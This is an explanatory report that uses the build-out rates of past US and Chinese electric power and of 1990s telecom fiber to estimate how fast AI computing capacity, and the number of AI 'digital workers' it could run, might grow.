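# How fast past infrastructure was built, and what it implies for the growth of AI computing capacity

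## How growth in infrastructure is measured and compared

AI computing capacity consists of specialised chips and the buildings and electricity that keep them running. Companies use it to train and run AI models, and it limits how many copies of a model can work at once. If an AI could do an accountant's whole job, copying the software would cost almost nothing, but each working copy would need chips. The number of AI accountants would depend on how many chips exist and how fast people can build more. Electric grids, fiber networks, semiconductor factories and cloud data centers all had to expand after demand appeared. Their histories offer one way to judge how fast AI capacity could grow, if the measurements are comparable.

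### How many AI workers the chips could run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, by the research group Epoch AI, roughly estimates how many tokens (words or pieces of words) GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, could generate a day. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware for running models had the computing power of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough for GPT-5 to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, was about 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

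Converting tokens into workers is harder. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equivalent to that of 80 million people. But in software tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, the same output is equivalent to that of 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to estimate 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. These workers can do only the tasks that the model can already do, so the figure is not a count of replaceable jobs.

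An interval that wide makes the 7 million nearly useless as a headcount. The arithmetic behind it is more useful:

number of AI workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one day's work

If the model and the work stay the same, tokens per worker are fixed, so the number of workers grows exactly as fast as token output. This is true whether it started at 400,000 or at 300 million, so uncertainty about the level does not make the growth rate uncertain.

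Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, reach a similar order of magnitude for AI research. They estimate that once AI systems match experts at this research, one leading developer's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, if running the systems costs about what it does now. Such companies employ thousands today. Chan and colleagues also note that developers can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The history of infrastructure is relevant to the hardware.

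### Training, inference and idle chips

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A training run occupies a large block of chips, sometimes for three months or more, and then frees them. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and continues for as long as anyone uses the model. The number of AI workers depends on inference.

During inference, a chip first processes the whole request and then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token requires a pass through the model, so how fast the chip can read its memory often matters more than how fast it can calculate. Providers therefore process many requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each. Larger batches produce more tokens in total but slow each user's answer.

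Inference also needs standing capacity, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*. Providers cannot store an unused chip-hour and sell it later. Loading a model onto a chip takes seconds to minutes, too long to meet a sudden surge, so providers keep enough copies loaded for the busiest hour. On one public marketplace that Zhu examined, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times the traffic of the quietest. A fleet sized for that peak is 69% busy on average. With a 10% safety margin, it is 63% busy, so the provider owns about 1.6 chips for every chip's worth of average demand. Planners may leave further room for bursts. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) assumes that serving chips run at no more than 80% of capacity, so 1,000 chips' worth of requests requires 1,250 chips.

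How much this matters for AI workers depends on whether the job can wait. An AI that answers customer calls needs capacity when customers call, while one that reconciles accounts can run overnight on chips that would otherwise sit idle. The same fleet could therefore support more AIs doing accounts than answering calls. Providers already charge about half price for work that can be delayed.

### Growth factors and doubling times

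The annual growth factor, g, is capacity at the end of a year divided by capacity at its start. Over n years the average factor is the nth root of the total increase. At a constant g, the doubling time in months is

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 26% a year, a factor of 1.26×, gives a doubling time of 36 months. Applied to Epoch AI's 7 million workers, with the model held fixed, that rate would produce about 22 million after five years. A factor of 2× would produce 224 million.

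### Stock and additions

Those factors can describe two different quantities. The installed stock is everything in service at a given moment, while annual additions are what builders bring into service during a year. If an asset lasts L years and A(t) stands for the additions of year t, the stock S(t) at the end of that year is

S(t) = A(t) + A(t−1) + … + A(t−L+1)

If a builder adds 100 units a year and each lasts five years, the stock grows fivefold, from 100 units after the first year to 500 after the fifth, even though annual additions stay constant. From the sixth year, the stock stays at 500 because the 100 new units only replace 100 old ones.

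The AI buildout shows a subtler version of this. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. In a simplified yearly series that starts at one unit and grows by those factors, additions are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5, and the stock is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5. In the third year additions grow 2.5× but the stock grows 3.1×, and in the fourth year the stock grows 2.7×. The stock's growth factor keeps falling toward 2.5× after the growth factor for additions has settled there, so anyone watching only the stock would see a slowdown in construction later than it happened.

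Retirements barely change that series. AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. With a three-year life, the first unit is retired in year four, leaving a stock of 58.5 instead of 59.5. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, omits retirements because fast growth makes them small. Omitting them would become inaccurate if additions levelled off, since keeping a stock of five-year assets level means replacing a fifth of its units every year. The database also counts chips at delivery, before some of them are running in a data center, so its totals somewhat exceed the installed stock.

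### Dollars, physical units and service

A buildout's measured growth rate also depends on the unit used. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* lists Nvidia's shipments in chips, watts, dollars and H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI converts other chips by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations, a kind of low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

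The table adds up Nvidia's shipments in two quarters, two years apart. These are additions, not stock.

| Unit | Second quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2024 | Annual growth factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 226,000 | 873,000 | 1.96× | 12 months |
| Rated power of the chips | 91 megawatts | 544 megawatts | 2.45× | 9 months |
| Cost of the chips | $2.7 billion | $18.9 billion | 2.64× | 9 months |
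| H100-equivalents | 71,000 | 682,000 | 3.09× | 7 months |

Nvidia's main product changed over those two years, from the A100 in 2022 to the H100. The A100 has about a third of the H100's computing power, draws 400 watts rather than 700, and cost about half as much. So computing power grew fastest, followed by spending, power draw, and the number of chips. For the same shipments, two years' growth is 1.6 times as large when measured in computing power as when measured in power draw.

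H100-equivalents measure equipment by its specifications on paper and leave out memory speed, which inference often depends on. Users receive tokens, and the number of tokens that chips can produce varies with the request. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, a large model with freely available weights. Those chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second with requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, but only 500 million with requests of 128,000 tokens, as in long programming sessions. Because the same hardware's output can differ fortyfold, any figure for inference capacity has to name a model and a type of request.

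The gap affects growth rates as well as levels. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity for agentic inference, which lets a model carry out long tasks, had grown 4.6× in a year while computing power grew 2.6×. Tokens are the better unit for estimating how many AI workers could run. Physical units are safer for comparing AI with power stations or fiber networks, because tokens also reflect progress in chip design and software that has nothing to do with how fast people can build. Dollar figures are the easiest to find but the least reliable, because prices change.

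### Forecasting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting predicts an outcome from what happened in similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid its foundations in 1979. They argued that forecasters neglect the spread of outcomes in comparable ventures, and that this is perhaps the largest source of error. They called the remedy the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) how the outside view became a working method.

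*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes the procedure in three steps: choose a class of similar past projects, establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, and adjust the forecast accordingly. Planners of a new subway would collect the cost overruns of earlier subways and ask why their own forecast should be more accurate than those of the earlier planners. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that the adjustment moves the planners' best guess toward the average of the class and widens their range of uncertainty to match the range in the class.

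Most of the difficulty is in the first step, identifying the right class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says this takes "both art and science", and warns that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent. A subway planner can look at other subways, but it is much less clear whether AI data centers belong with power plants, earlier computing equipment or wartime factories.

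*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) shows how much a forecast can depend on which past technologies are chosen for comparison. It estimates how fast the world could install electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen. Wind and solar power grew by an average of 39% a year worldwide. A second class of eleven technologies, including American aircraft in the Second World War, French nuclear power and smartphones, averaged 126%. The European Union wanted 100 gigawatts of electrolysers by 2030. The estimated chance of reaching that target was 0.2% using growth rates from wind and solar, and 49% using those from the second class. However, only the wartime American cases in the second class grew by more than 100% a year, so the 126% average overstates the growth of every peacetime case.

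Both classes also consist of technologies that succeeded. Odenweller and colleagues chose wind and solar as established successes and measured them over the years of their fastest relative growth. A technology that stalled as a set of pilot plants has no impressive growth curve to fit, so it rarely enters a class. This selection bias makes rapid growth look more normal than it was. Successes are reasonable evidence for how fast builders can go when customers and money keep coming, but poor evidence for how fast a new technology will grow, since for many technologies the customers and money never arrived.

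Past growth rates can also understate how fast something could have been built. Odenweller and colleagues note that while a technology cannot yet compete on price, its growth mostly reflects how much support governments gave it. Slow growth may therefore reflect low demand rather than a limit on how fast anyone could build, and the growth rate alone doesn't show which.

### What to record for each case

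For that reason each past buildout needs more than one number. Six measurements make the cases comparable:

- When demand appeared. Starting the clock at the invention of a technology instead of the arrival of paying customers can add decades of near-zero growth.
- The size of the stock at that point. Doubling a handful of pilot plants is a different feat from doubling a national grid.
- The fastest growth sustained over several years, with its unit, and whether it refers to stock or additions. Only capacity that entered service counts. Of the electrolyser capacity announced worldwide for completion by 2023, 80% still had no final investment decision when Odenweller and colleagues wrote.
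- The lead time from decision or order to working capacity, which determines how long supply takes to respond to a surprise in demand.
- The binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage set the pace. It could be money, equipment, labour, permits or a lack of customers, and it can change partway through.
- How growth ended. A buildout that stopped because everyone had what they needed supports a different forecast from one that ran out of parts or out of credit.

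## Electric power, from the first stations to later building booms

The American power industry began on September 4, 1882, when Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station opened in New York. It had 59 customers, who paid about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour to run electric lights. In 1889 the country's generators had a combined capacity of 201 megawatts, about a fifth of what one large nuclear reactor produces today. By April 2026 the total was 1,297 gigawatts, more than 6,000 times as much.

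Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives total capacity for selected years from 1889 to 1954, including the generators that factories and railroads ran for themselves. Figures from 1950 onward come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2026). The EIA series covers only utilities until 1988 and all producers afterward, so the table leaves out the 1980s. Additions are net of retirements.

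| Period | Capacity at start (GW) | Capacity at end (GW) | Annual growth factor | Average net addition per year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 1.25× | 0.2 |
| 1899–1912 | 1.9 | 11.0 | 1.14× | 0.7 |
| 1912–1920 | 11.0 | 19.4 | 1.07× | 1.1 |
| 1920–1929 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 1.08× | 2.1 |
| 1929–1939 | 38.7 | 49.4 | 1.02× | 1.1 |
| 1939–1954 | 49.4 | 118.8 | 1.06× | 4.6 |
| 1950–1960 | 69.2 | 167.1 | 1.09× | 9.8 |
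| 1960–1970 | 167.1 | 336.4 | 1.07× | 16.9 |
| 1970–1980 | 336.4 | 578.6 | 1.06× | 24.2 |
| 1990–2000 | 734.1 | 811.7 | 1.01× | 7.8 |
| 2000–2005 | 811.7 | 978.0 | 1.04× | 33.3 |
| 2005–2020 | 978.0 | 1,115.7 | 1.01× | 9.2 |
| 2020–2025 | 1,115.7 | 1,279.2 | 1.03× | 32.7 |

### The first fifty years

Electric capacity grew fastest in percentage terms when the total was smallest. In the 1890s it doubled about every three years, although builders added less than 0.2 gigawatts in an average year. In the 1920s it took nine years to double, but average annual additions were more than ten times as large.

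The growth factor also depends on whose generators one counts. Between 1902 and 1929, the capacity of electric utilities grew 1.13× a year, but total capacity grew only 1.10× a year. Some of the utilities' growth replaced generators that their customers had been running, so utility figures alone overstate the growth in total supply. Railroads, mines, farms and service businesses owned 3.3 gigawatts of generating capacity in 1912 and 1.4 gigawatts in 1929.

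Electricity use grew faster than generating capacity. Americans used 6 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 118 billion in 1929, according to the Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*. Use grew almost twentyfold while capacity grew thirteenfold, so each kilowatt of capacity supplied about 3,000 kilowatt-hours in 1929, up from about 2,000 in 1902. Edison's company had encouraged customers to buy motors so that the same generators could power motors by day and lamps by night.

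Alternating current and steam turbines made the expansion cheaper. Alternating current let utilities send power over long distances, so one large plant could replace many small ones that had each served a few blocks. In 1896, for example, the Niagara Falls plant began supplying Buffalo, 20 miles away. Large plants also suited steam turbines, which cost less per kilowatt as they got bigger. Utilities' steam turbine capacity grew from 0.1 gigawatts in 1902 to 17 gigawatts in 1927, or 1.22× a year, while the industry as a whole grew 1.13× a year. By 1932 the price of residential electricity had fallen to 5.6 cents a kilowatt-hour.

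The expansion ended with too much capacity. Utilities increased their capacity by 37% between 1927 and 1932, but the Depression left Americans using slightly less electricity in 1932 than in 1927. Large plants take years to build, so companies were still finishing projects they had started in the boom. From 1932 to 1937, utility capacity grew by less than 4%.

### Why factories were slow to switch

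Industry used more than half of American electricity in 1929, but factories had taken decades to adopt electric motors. By Devine's figures, electric motors made up less than 1% of the power capacity driving factory machinery in 1889, 5% in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919, 78% in 1929 and 86% in 1939. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) describes a similar rise, from 10% in 1900 to 80% in 1930.

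Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains the delay by how factories used power. In a typical steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when most of the machines were idle, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.

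At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else. One motor in a textile mill might drive more than a thousand looms. This saved money for factories that would otherwise have used a small, inefficient steam engine, but large factories often had efficient engines already and gained little. From the 1890s some manufacturers divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Finally they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

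The last arrangement, called unit drive, produced most of the benefit. Manufacturers could place machines in the order that the work required and run cranes through the space where the shafts had been. They could also expand one department without stopping the others. But they had to redesign the factory and much of its equipment. By 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product lines for unit drive. Machines designed for it from the start probably did not become common until after the First World War.

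David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, argue that factories were slow to electrify largely because replacing a factory that still worked did not pay. Electrification gained momentum only after 1914–1917, when utility prices fell substantially in real terms. The strong investment climate of the 1920s then let manufacturers build new plants around unit drive. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to both labor and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David had earlier used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to help explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

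Utilities sought out factories as customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free. Many small firms that could not afford their own power plants first got electricity from utilities. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919 and 64% in 1929, according to Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*.

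The horsepower figures somewhat exaggerate how much more work the motors did. Unit drive required several times as much motor capacity as the older arrangements, because every machine needed a motor big enough for its own heaviest load. Factories converted slowly, and utilities could sell more power only as fast as manufacturers rebuilt. Builders could therefore perhaps have exceeded the 1.10× annual growth of 1902–1929 if customers had been ready.

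### Reaching the farms

In 1932, half a century after Pearl Street, more than 80% of urban homes had electricity but only 11% of farms did. The country had spare generating capacity at the time, but farms lacked power lines. A mile of line serves a handful of customers in farmland and hundreds in a city, so private utilities had little reason to build in the countryside.

Under the Rural Electrification Act of 1936, the federal government lent money to cooperatives that would build and run their own lines, and it sold them cheap power from federal dams. The share of farms with electricity rose to 35% by 1941, almost half by 1945 and almost 80% by 1950. Once federal loans were available to pay for the lines, most of rural America got electricity within about 15 years.

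### The long postwar expansion

US generating capacity grew 9% a year in the 1950s, faster than in the 1920s and from a base several times as large. This is probably the best American example of a big power system growing quickly for a long time. Demand was strong and unusually predictable because electricity prices kept falling and households kept buying appliances, so a utility that started building a plant could be fairly sure of selling its output. In the 1960s demand still grew by nearly 7.5% a year.

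Utilities ordered new plants as if this would continue. They ordered less than 1 gigawatt of nuclear capacity in the 1950s and 87 gigawatts in the 1960s. Between 1971 and 1974 they ordered another 131 reactors, which at an average of about 1.1 gigawatts each would have added 144 gigawatts, more than two-fifths of all the generating capacity that existed in 1970.

Then fuel prices jumped and construction costs rose. Electricity prices, which had fallen for most of the industry's history, rose by an average of 11% a year during the 1970s. Demand growth slowed to just over 4% a year, but capacity continued to grow by about 6% because utilities were still finishing plants they had ordered earlier. Between 1975 and 1980 utilities cancelled 63 reactors, and after 1978 they ordered no more that decade.

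Long lead times made the forecasting mistake worse. A utility choosing a nuclear plant had to predict demand many years ahead, and it had already spent much of the money by the time it learned that the prediction was wrong. New environmental and technical requirements lengthened construction further, and high inflation and interest rates made each year of delay more expensive.

### The gas-plant boom around 2000

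The next boom relied on plants that were much quicker to build. Most were combined-cycle plants, in which a gas turbine generates electricity and its hot exhaust makes steam for a second turbine. EIA attributes their popularity to low capital costs, short construction times, easy siting and an existing network of gas pipelines. Many of the builders were independent companies rather than traditional utilities. They were responding to deregulation of the power sector, according to *EIA projects smaller power generation additions through 2040*.

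The year-end totals in *Total Electric Net Summer Capacity, All Sectors* show how abruptly construction rose and fell. Net additions averaged 4 gigawatts a year from 1995 to 1999. They then ran as follows:

| Year | Net addition (GW) | Growth in total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25.8 | 3.3% |
| 2001 | 36.6 | 4.5% |
| 2002 | 57.0 | 6.7% |
| 2003 | 43.1 | 4.8% |
| 2004 | 14.5 | 1.5% |

A mature industry thus increased its annual capacity additions about fourteenfold in a few years. But the stock was already so large that even the record year increased it by only 6.7%, less than the average annual growth of the 1950s. Gas capacity alone grew much faster, from 253 to 313 gigawatts in 2002, a factor of 1.24, according to *Electric Power Annual 2010 Data Tables* (2011). That 60-gigawatt increase exceeded the net addition for the whole system because oil-fired capacity shrank that year.

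The boom ended because it had created what EIA calls excess generating capacity. In the years after 2005, annual additions ranged from 12 to 21 gigawatts. Gross additions were 48.8 gigawatts in 2003, and no later year through 2018 came close. The 2018 figure was 31.3 gigawatts, according to COMPRESSORtech2's *Gas-Fired Power Generation Increased In ‘18* (2019). Additions of combined-cycle plants in 2022 were about 80% below their 2002 and 2003 record, according to EIA (2022).

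Patel and Dean (2025) write in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* that General Electric, Siemens and other turbine makers expanded massively in the early 2000s, and that the resulting overcapacity almost bankrupted them. "Almost bankrupted" is hard to check because they do not give the companies' losses, but the construction figures clearly show that demand collapsed. Those figures also mean that the 2002 peak was not a physical limit, since builders stopped for lack of buyers while the factories could still have made more turbines.

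### China since 2000

By official count, China's generating capacity grew from about 319 gigawatts in 2000 to about 3,350 at the end of 2024. That is about 10% a year, the same as the American average between 1902 and 1929, but on a much larger system. In 2024 alone China added about 430 gigawatts, more than seven times the American record for a single year.

Most of the 2024 addition was solar and wind, which produce much less electricity per gigawatt of capacity than coal or nuclear plants running steadily. But China's generation has also grown quickly. Patel and Dean note that China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and that its generation has been growing more than ten times as fast. The growth ratio is so high partly because American consumption has been flat or growing slowly for over 20 years, so almost any growth would be a large multiple of it.

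China also makes most of what a power system needs. Its factories can produce about 1,000 gigawatts of solar panels a year, compared with 20 in the United States, and it dominates the manufacture of high-voltage transformers and switchgear. During these decades it was also building cities and heavy industry that needed the power. A country with slower demand growth and fewer equipment factories might not be able to match its pace. Still, China's record is strong evidence that a large grid can grow by 10% a year, and that the American peak of 57 gigawatts is well below the most a country can build.

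### American power supply in 2026

In the twelve months to April 2026, US power capacity rose by 55 gigawatts, or 4.4%, almost equal to the 2002 record. But 28 gigawatts of that was solar and 18 was batteries, which store electricity without generating any. Solar farms typically average 15–25% of their rated output over a year, so the new solar supplies about as much energy as 4 to 7 gigawatts running continuously. Gas capacity rose by 8 gigawatts. For a data center that needs power day and night, the recent additions are considerably less useful than the gas plants added in 2002.

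People disagree about whether the expected growth in electricity demand from data centers and other new sources is unusual. Axios pointed out in January 2026 that the country had met faster percentage growth in demand in past decades than experts now predict. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, replied that the load is now far larger than in the 1970s and 1980s, and called the expected increase "relatively large and possibly unprecedented" in absolute terms.

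The same percentage growth in generating capacity requires more construction today than in 1975 because the existing base is larger. Growth of 4% would have meant 20 gigawatts of new capacity in 1975 and would mean 52 gigawatts today. To match the percentage growth of the 1950s, builders would have to add 119 gigawatts in a year, about twice the record.

The industry that builds power plants in the United States doesn't seem to have grown along with the grid. Net additions of generating capacity averaged 31 gigawatts a year from 1970 to 1975, 33 from 2000 to 2005 and 33 from 2020 to 2025. Existing capacity more than tripled from the first period to the last, so about the same amount of building produced annual growth of 7.9%, then 3.8%, then 2.8%. This favors forecasting additions in gigawatts rather than as a percentage of existing capacity. However, weak demand ended the first two booms,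 so none of the three averages shows how much the industry could build if buyers kept ordering.

Gas turbines are one place where supply looks tight. Patel and Dean estimate that the three largest manufacturers expect to sell about $100 billion of turbines over five years, or roughly 100 gigawatts at an assumed price of about a dollar a watt. That would be 20 gigawatts a year worldwide, a third of the gas capacity that the United States alone gained in 2002. American plans were also modest. In mid-2025, developers intended to add 18.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle plants by 2028, of which 4.3 were under construction, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025).

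Higher prices could bring more turbines. Power generation is only about 7% of the cost of a data center, so Patel and Dean argue that AI companies could afford to pay double. An extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of the manufacturers' current capital spending. But the manufacturers have reason to be cautious, because a turbine factory normally needs decades of orders to pay for itself and they remember what happened after the last boom. Buyers could remove much of the financial risk by paying enough up front, but the factories would still take time to build.

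Connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid takes more than five years, while a data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two to build. A company that starts both at once could have a data center full of expensive chips three years before the new power arrives. Some companies avoid the wait by generating electricity on site. Companies could also use spare capacity in the existing grid, which is sized for a few hours of peak demand. Patel and Dean cite a Duke University study that found room for 76 gigawatts of data centers if the data centers agreed to cut their use for 0.25% of the year, about 22 hours. They estimate that even if AI companies used all of it, it would cover only the growth from 2026 to 2028 in the fastest scenarios.

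## Telecommunications fiber, 1996 to 2001

In the late 1990s, telephone and internet companies built too much optical fiber, the strands of glass that carry data as pulses of light. Like the American utilities that overbuilt in the 1970s and again around 2000, they expected demand to grow faster than it did, but their forecasts were off by a much larger margin. In 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act to open local and long-distance service to competition, and new companies began building networks alongside the old ones.

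### Counting the fiber

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, surveyed carriers every year. Kraushaar's *Fiber Deployment Update* illustrates the two units, route miles and fiber miles, with two cables of ten strands each that run side by side for 100 miles. Together they make 100 route miles and 2,000 fiber miles. Route miles indicate how far a network reaches, while fiber miles are a better guide to how much it could carry.

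Galbi (2000), in *Growth in the “New Economy”*, combined the FCC's figures into national totals. The additions below are the differences between year-end totals.

| Year | Fiber miles added (millions) | Stock at year-end (millions) | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 25% |
| 1992 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 23% |
| 1993 | 1.8 | 10.0 | 22% |
| 1994 | 1.8 | 11.8 | 18% |
| 1995 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 18% |
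| 1996 | 2.7 | 16.6 | 19% |
| 1997 | 2.7 | 19.3 | 16% |
| 1998 | 3.5 | 22.8 | 18% |

The boom is barely visible in the growth of the total fiber stock. Carriers added 70% more fiber in 1998 than in 1995, but the stock grew by about 18% a year after the Act, compared with 21% a year from 1990 to 1995. The established local telephone companies owned 77% of the fiber in 1995, and their growth was slowing. Their new local competitors' fiber grew by a factor of 1.65 a year between 1995 and 1999, but they started with less than 5% of the total.

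The boom happened in long-distance networks. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studied internet traffic at AT&T, found that long-distance fiber miles grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, or 1.50× a year. In the first half of the 1990s they had grown by only about 4% a year. Long-distance fiber had grown at a similar rate once before, by 1.56× a year between 1985 and 1988, but from a much smaller base. Carriers had less than half a million fiber miles in 1985, compared with 3.4 million in 1997.

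Sources disagree about when the long-distance boom began. In the FCC's figures, the long-distance stock grew by only 8% in 1998, and carriers added fewer miles than in 1997. But the glassmaker Corning reported that North American long-distance deployment rose 50% that year, according to Lightwave's *Corning predicts continued growth in worldwide fiber demand*. The FCC's survey was voluntary, so it probably missed some of the new builders.

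Market research supports the higher figures. AT&T, MCI, Sprint and WorldCom owned nearly three-quarters of the country's long-distance fiber in 1996 but only 30% in 1999, according to a study covered in Lightwave's *Year 2000 fiber deployment in North America*. Unless those four companies scrapped cable, the total must have grown roughly 2.5-fold in three years. The same study forecast that carriers would lay 11 million kilometers (6.8 million miles) of long-distance fiber in North America in 2000, more than twice the American long-distance stock that Kraushaar counted at the end of 1996.

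### Paying for it

Capital spending by publicly traded telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, or 1.21× a year, according to Doms in *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. Four companies had nationwide fiber networks in 1990, and ten had them by 2000. The country's fiber routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 miles in 2000, or 1.22× a year.

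Little of the money went into intercity trenches. Kraushaar estimated that a long-distance route cost about $65,000 a mile, so the additional 177,000 route miles would have cost $11.5 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry spent in 2000 alone. The real cost was probably higher, because the estimate comes from earlier networks with thinner cables, but most of the spending must still have gone elsewhere. Telecom companies were also building wireless networks, buying electronics and laying cable under city streets, which cost $1 million a mile or more, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002).

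Telecom companies owed $650 billion by the time bond defaults began, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*. That was more than five times what the service companies had invested in 2000.

Builders could move quickly partly because they followed existing routes. They buried much of the long-distance fiber beside railroads or ran it through abandoned pipelines. Stringing it along power lines could cost half as much as burying it. One trench could also serve several companies, because builders sold each other long-term rights to unused strands. Between January 1998 and June 1999, American long-haul carriers provided such rights over more than 64,000 route miles. The sales helped pay for construction, but Galbi warns that they may also have caused some fiber to be counted twice.

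Laying fiber was harder in cities. In Washington, D.C., companies dug up the same streets so often that the mayor imposed a moratorium on trenching, as Gerena recounts.

### Why capacity grew faster than cable

Digging a new route was expensive and extra fiber strands were comparatively cheap, so carriers usually installed more strands than they needed. The average long-distance route had about 28 strands in 1996, but Qwest, which had just begun building a national network, was averaging 44.

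An unused strand of fiber is called "dark". To light it, the carrier installs lasers and receivers at the ends and equipment along the route to keep the signal strong. The carrier can wait to buy this equipment until customers arrive, then choose the best available at the time. The network's current capacity therefore depends on the equipment installed so far, up to a limit set by the cable.

In the second half of the 1990s, that equipment improved greatly through wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many beams of light through one strand at once, each with a slightly different wavelength and its own stream of data. At the far end, a device separates the wavelengths, much as a prism separates colors. According to Doms, a leading system in 1996 sent eight wavelengths through a strand at 2.5 gigabits per second each, for a total of 20. By 2000, some systems sent 160 wavelengths, for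 a total of 400 gigabits per second. The capacity of the best equipment therefore grew twentyfold in four years without new trenches having to be dug.

A hypothetical carrier starts with 1,000 route miles and 28 strands on each route. Its route miles grow at the rate Doms gives for 1996–2000, its fiber miles grow at Odlyzko's rate for 1997–2001, and the capacity of each strand grows as fast as that of the best equipment did in 1996–2000. The periods don't quite match, but each is four years long.

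| Measure | At start | After four years | Increase | Annual growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route miles | 1,000 | 2,240 | 2.2× | 1.22× |
| Strands per route | 28 | 62.5 | 2.2× | 1.22× |
| Fiber miles | 28,000 | 140,000 | 5× | 1.50× |
| Capacity per strand (gigabits per second) | 20 | 400 | 20× | 2.11× |
| Potential capacity (fiber miles × capacity per strand) | 560,000 | 56 million | 100× | 3.16× |

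Potential capacity grows a hundredfold, while route length slightly more than doubles. On a logarithmic scale, better equipment accounts for about 65% of the growth, and longer routes and thicker cables account for about 17.5% each.

No carrier came near the figure in the last row, because that would have required the best equipment on every strand. Suppose this carrier lit half of its strands at the start and only 5% four years later. Its working capacity would still have grown tenfold, from 280,000 to 2.8 million, even with half as many fiber miles lit. Better equipment can therefore leave cable idle even when traffic is growing fast.

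The same improvement made undersea cable capacity much cheaper. In Galbi's list of transatlantic systems, TAT-12/13 cost $756 million in 1995 and could carry 23 gigabits per second. TAT-14, listed for 2000, cost about twice as much, at $1.5 billion, but could carry about 21 times as much, at 496 gigabits per second.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Builders justified this capacity by forecasting rapid growth in internet traffic. In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce published an estimate that traffic was doubling every 100 days. The estimate came from UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers, by way of another company's white paper. The chief executive of the fiber builder Level 3 and others repeated that figure or a similar one. Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. The FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium*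 still used the 100-day figure in February 2000.

The claim had been roughly true for a short time. *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that traffic on American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, grew from 16 terabytes in December 1994 to 1,500 in December 1996, doubling about every 112 days. Growth then slowed sharply. In October 1998, *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic was doubling about once a year.

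| Years elapsed | Growth if traffic doubles every 100 days | Growth if traffic doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13× | 2× |
| 2 | 158× | 4× |
| 3 | 1,980× | 8× |
| 4 | 25,000× | 16× |

After four years, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,500. Odlyzko later estimated backbone traffic at 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes in December 1997 and 40,000 to 70,000 terabytes in December 2001, which closely fits the slower rate. Doubling every 100 days from the middle of the 1997 range would have produced about 81 million terabytes in December 2001.

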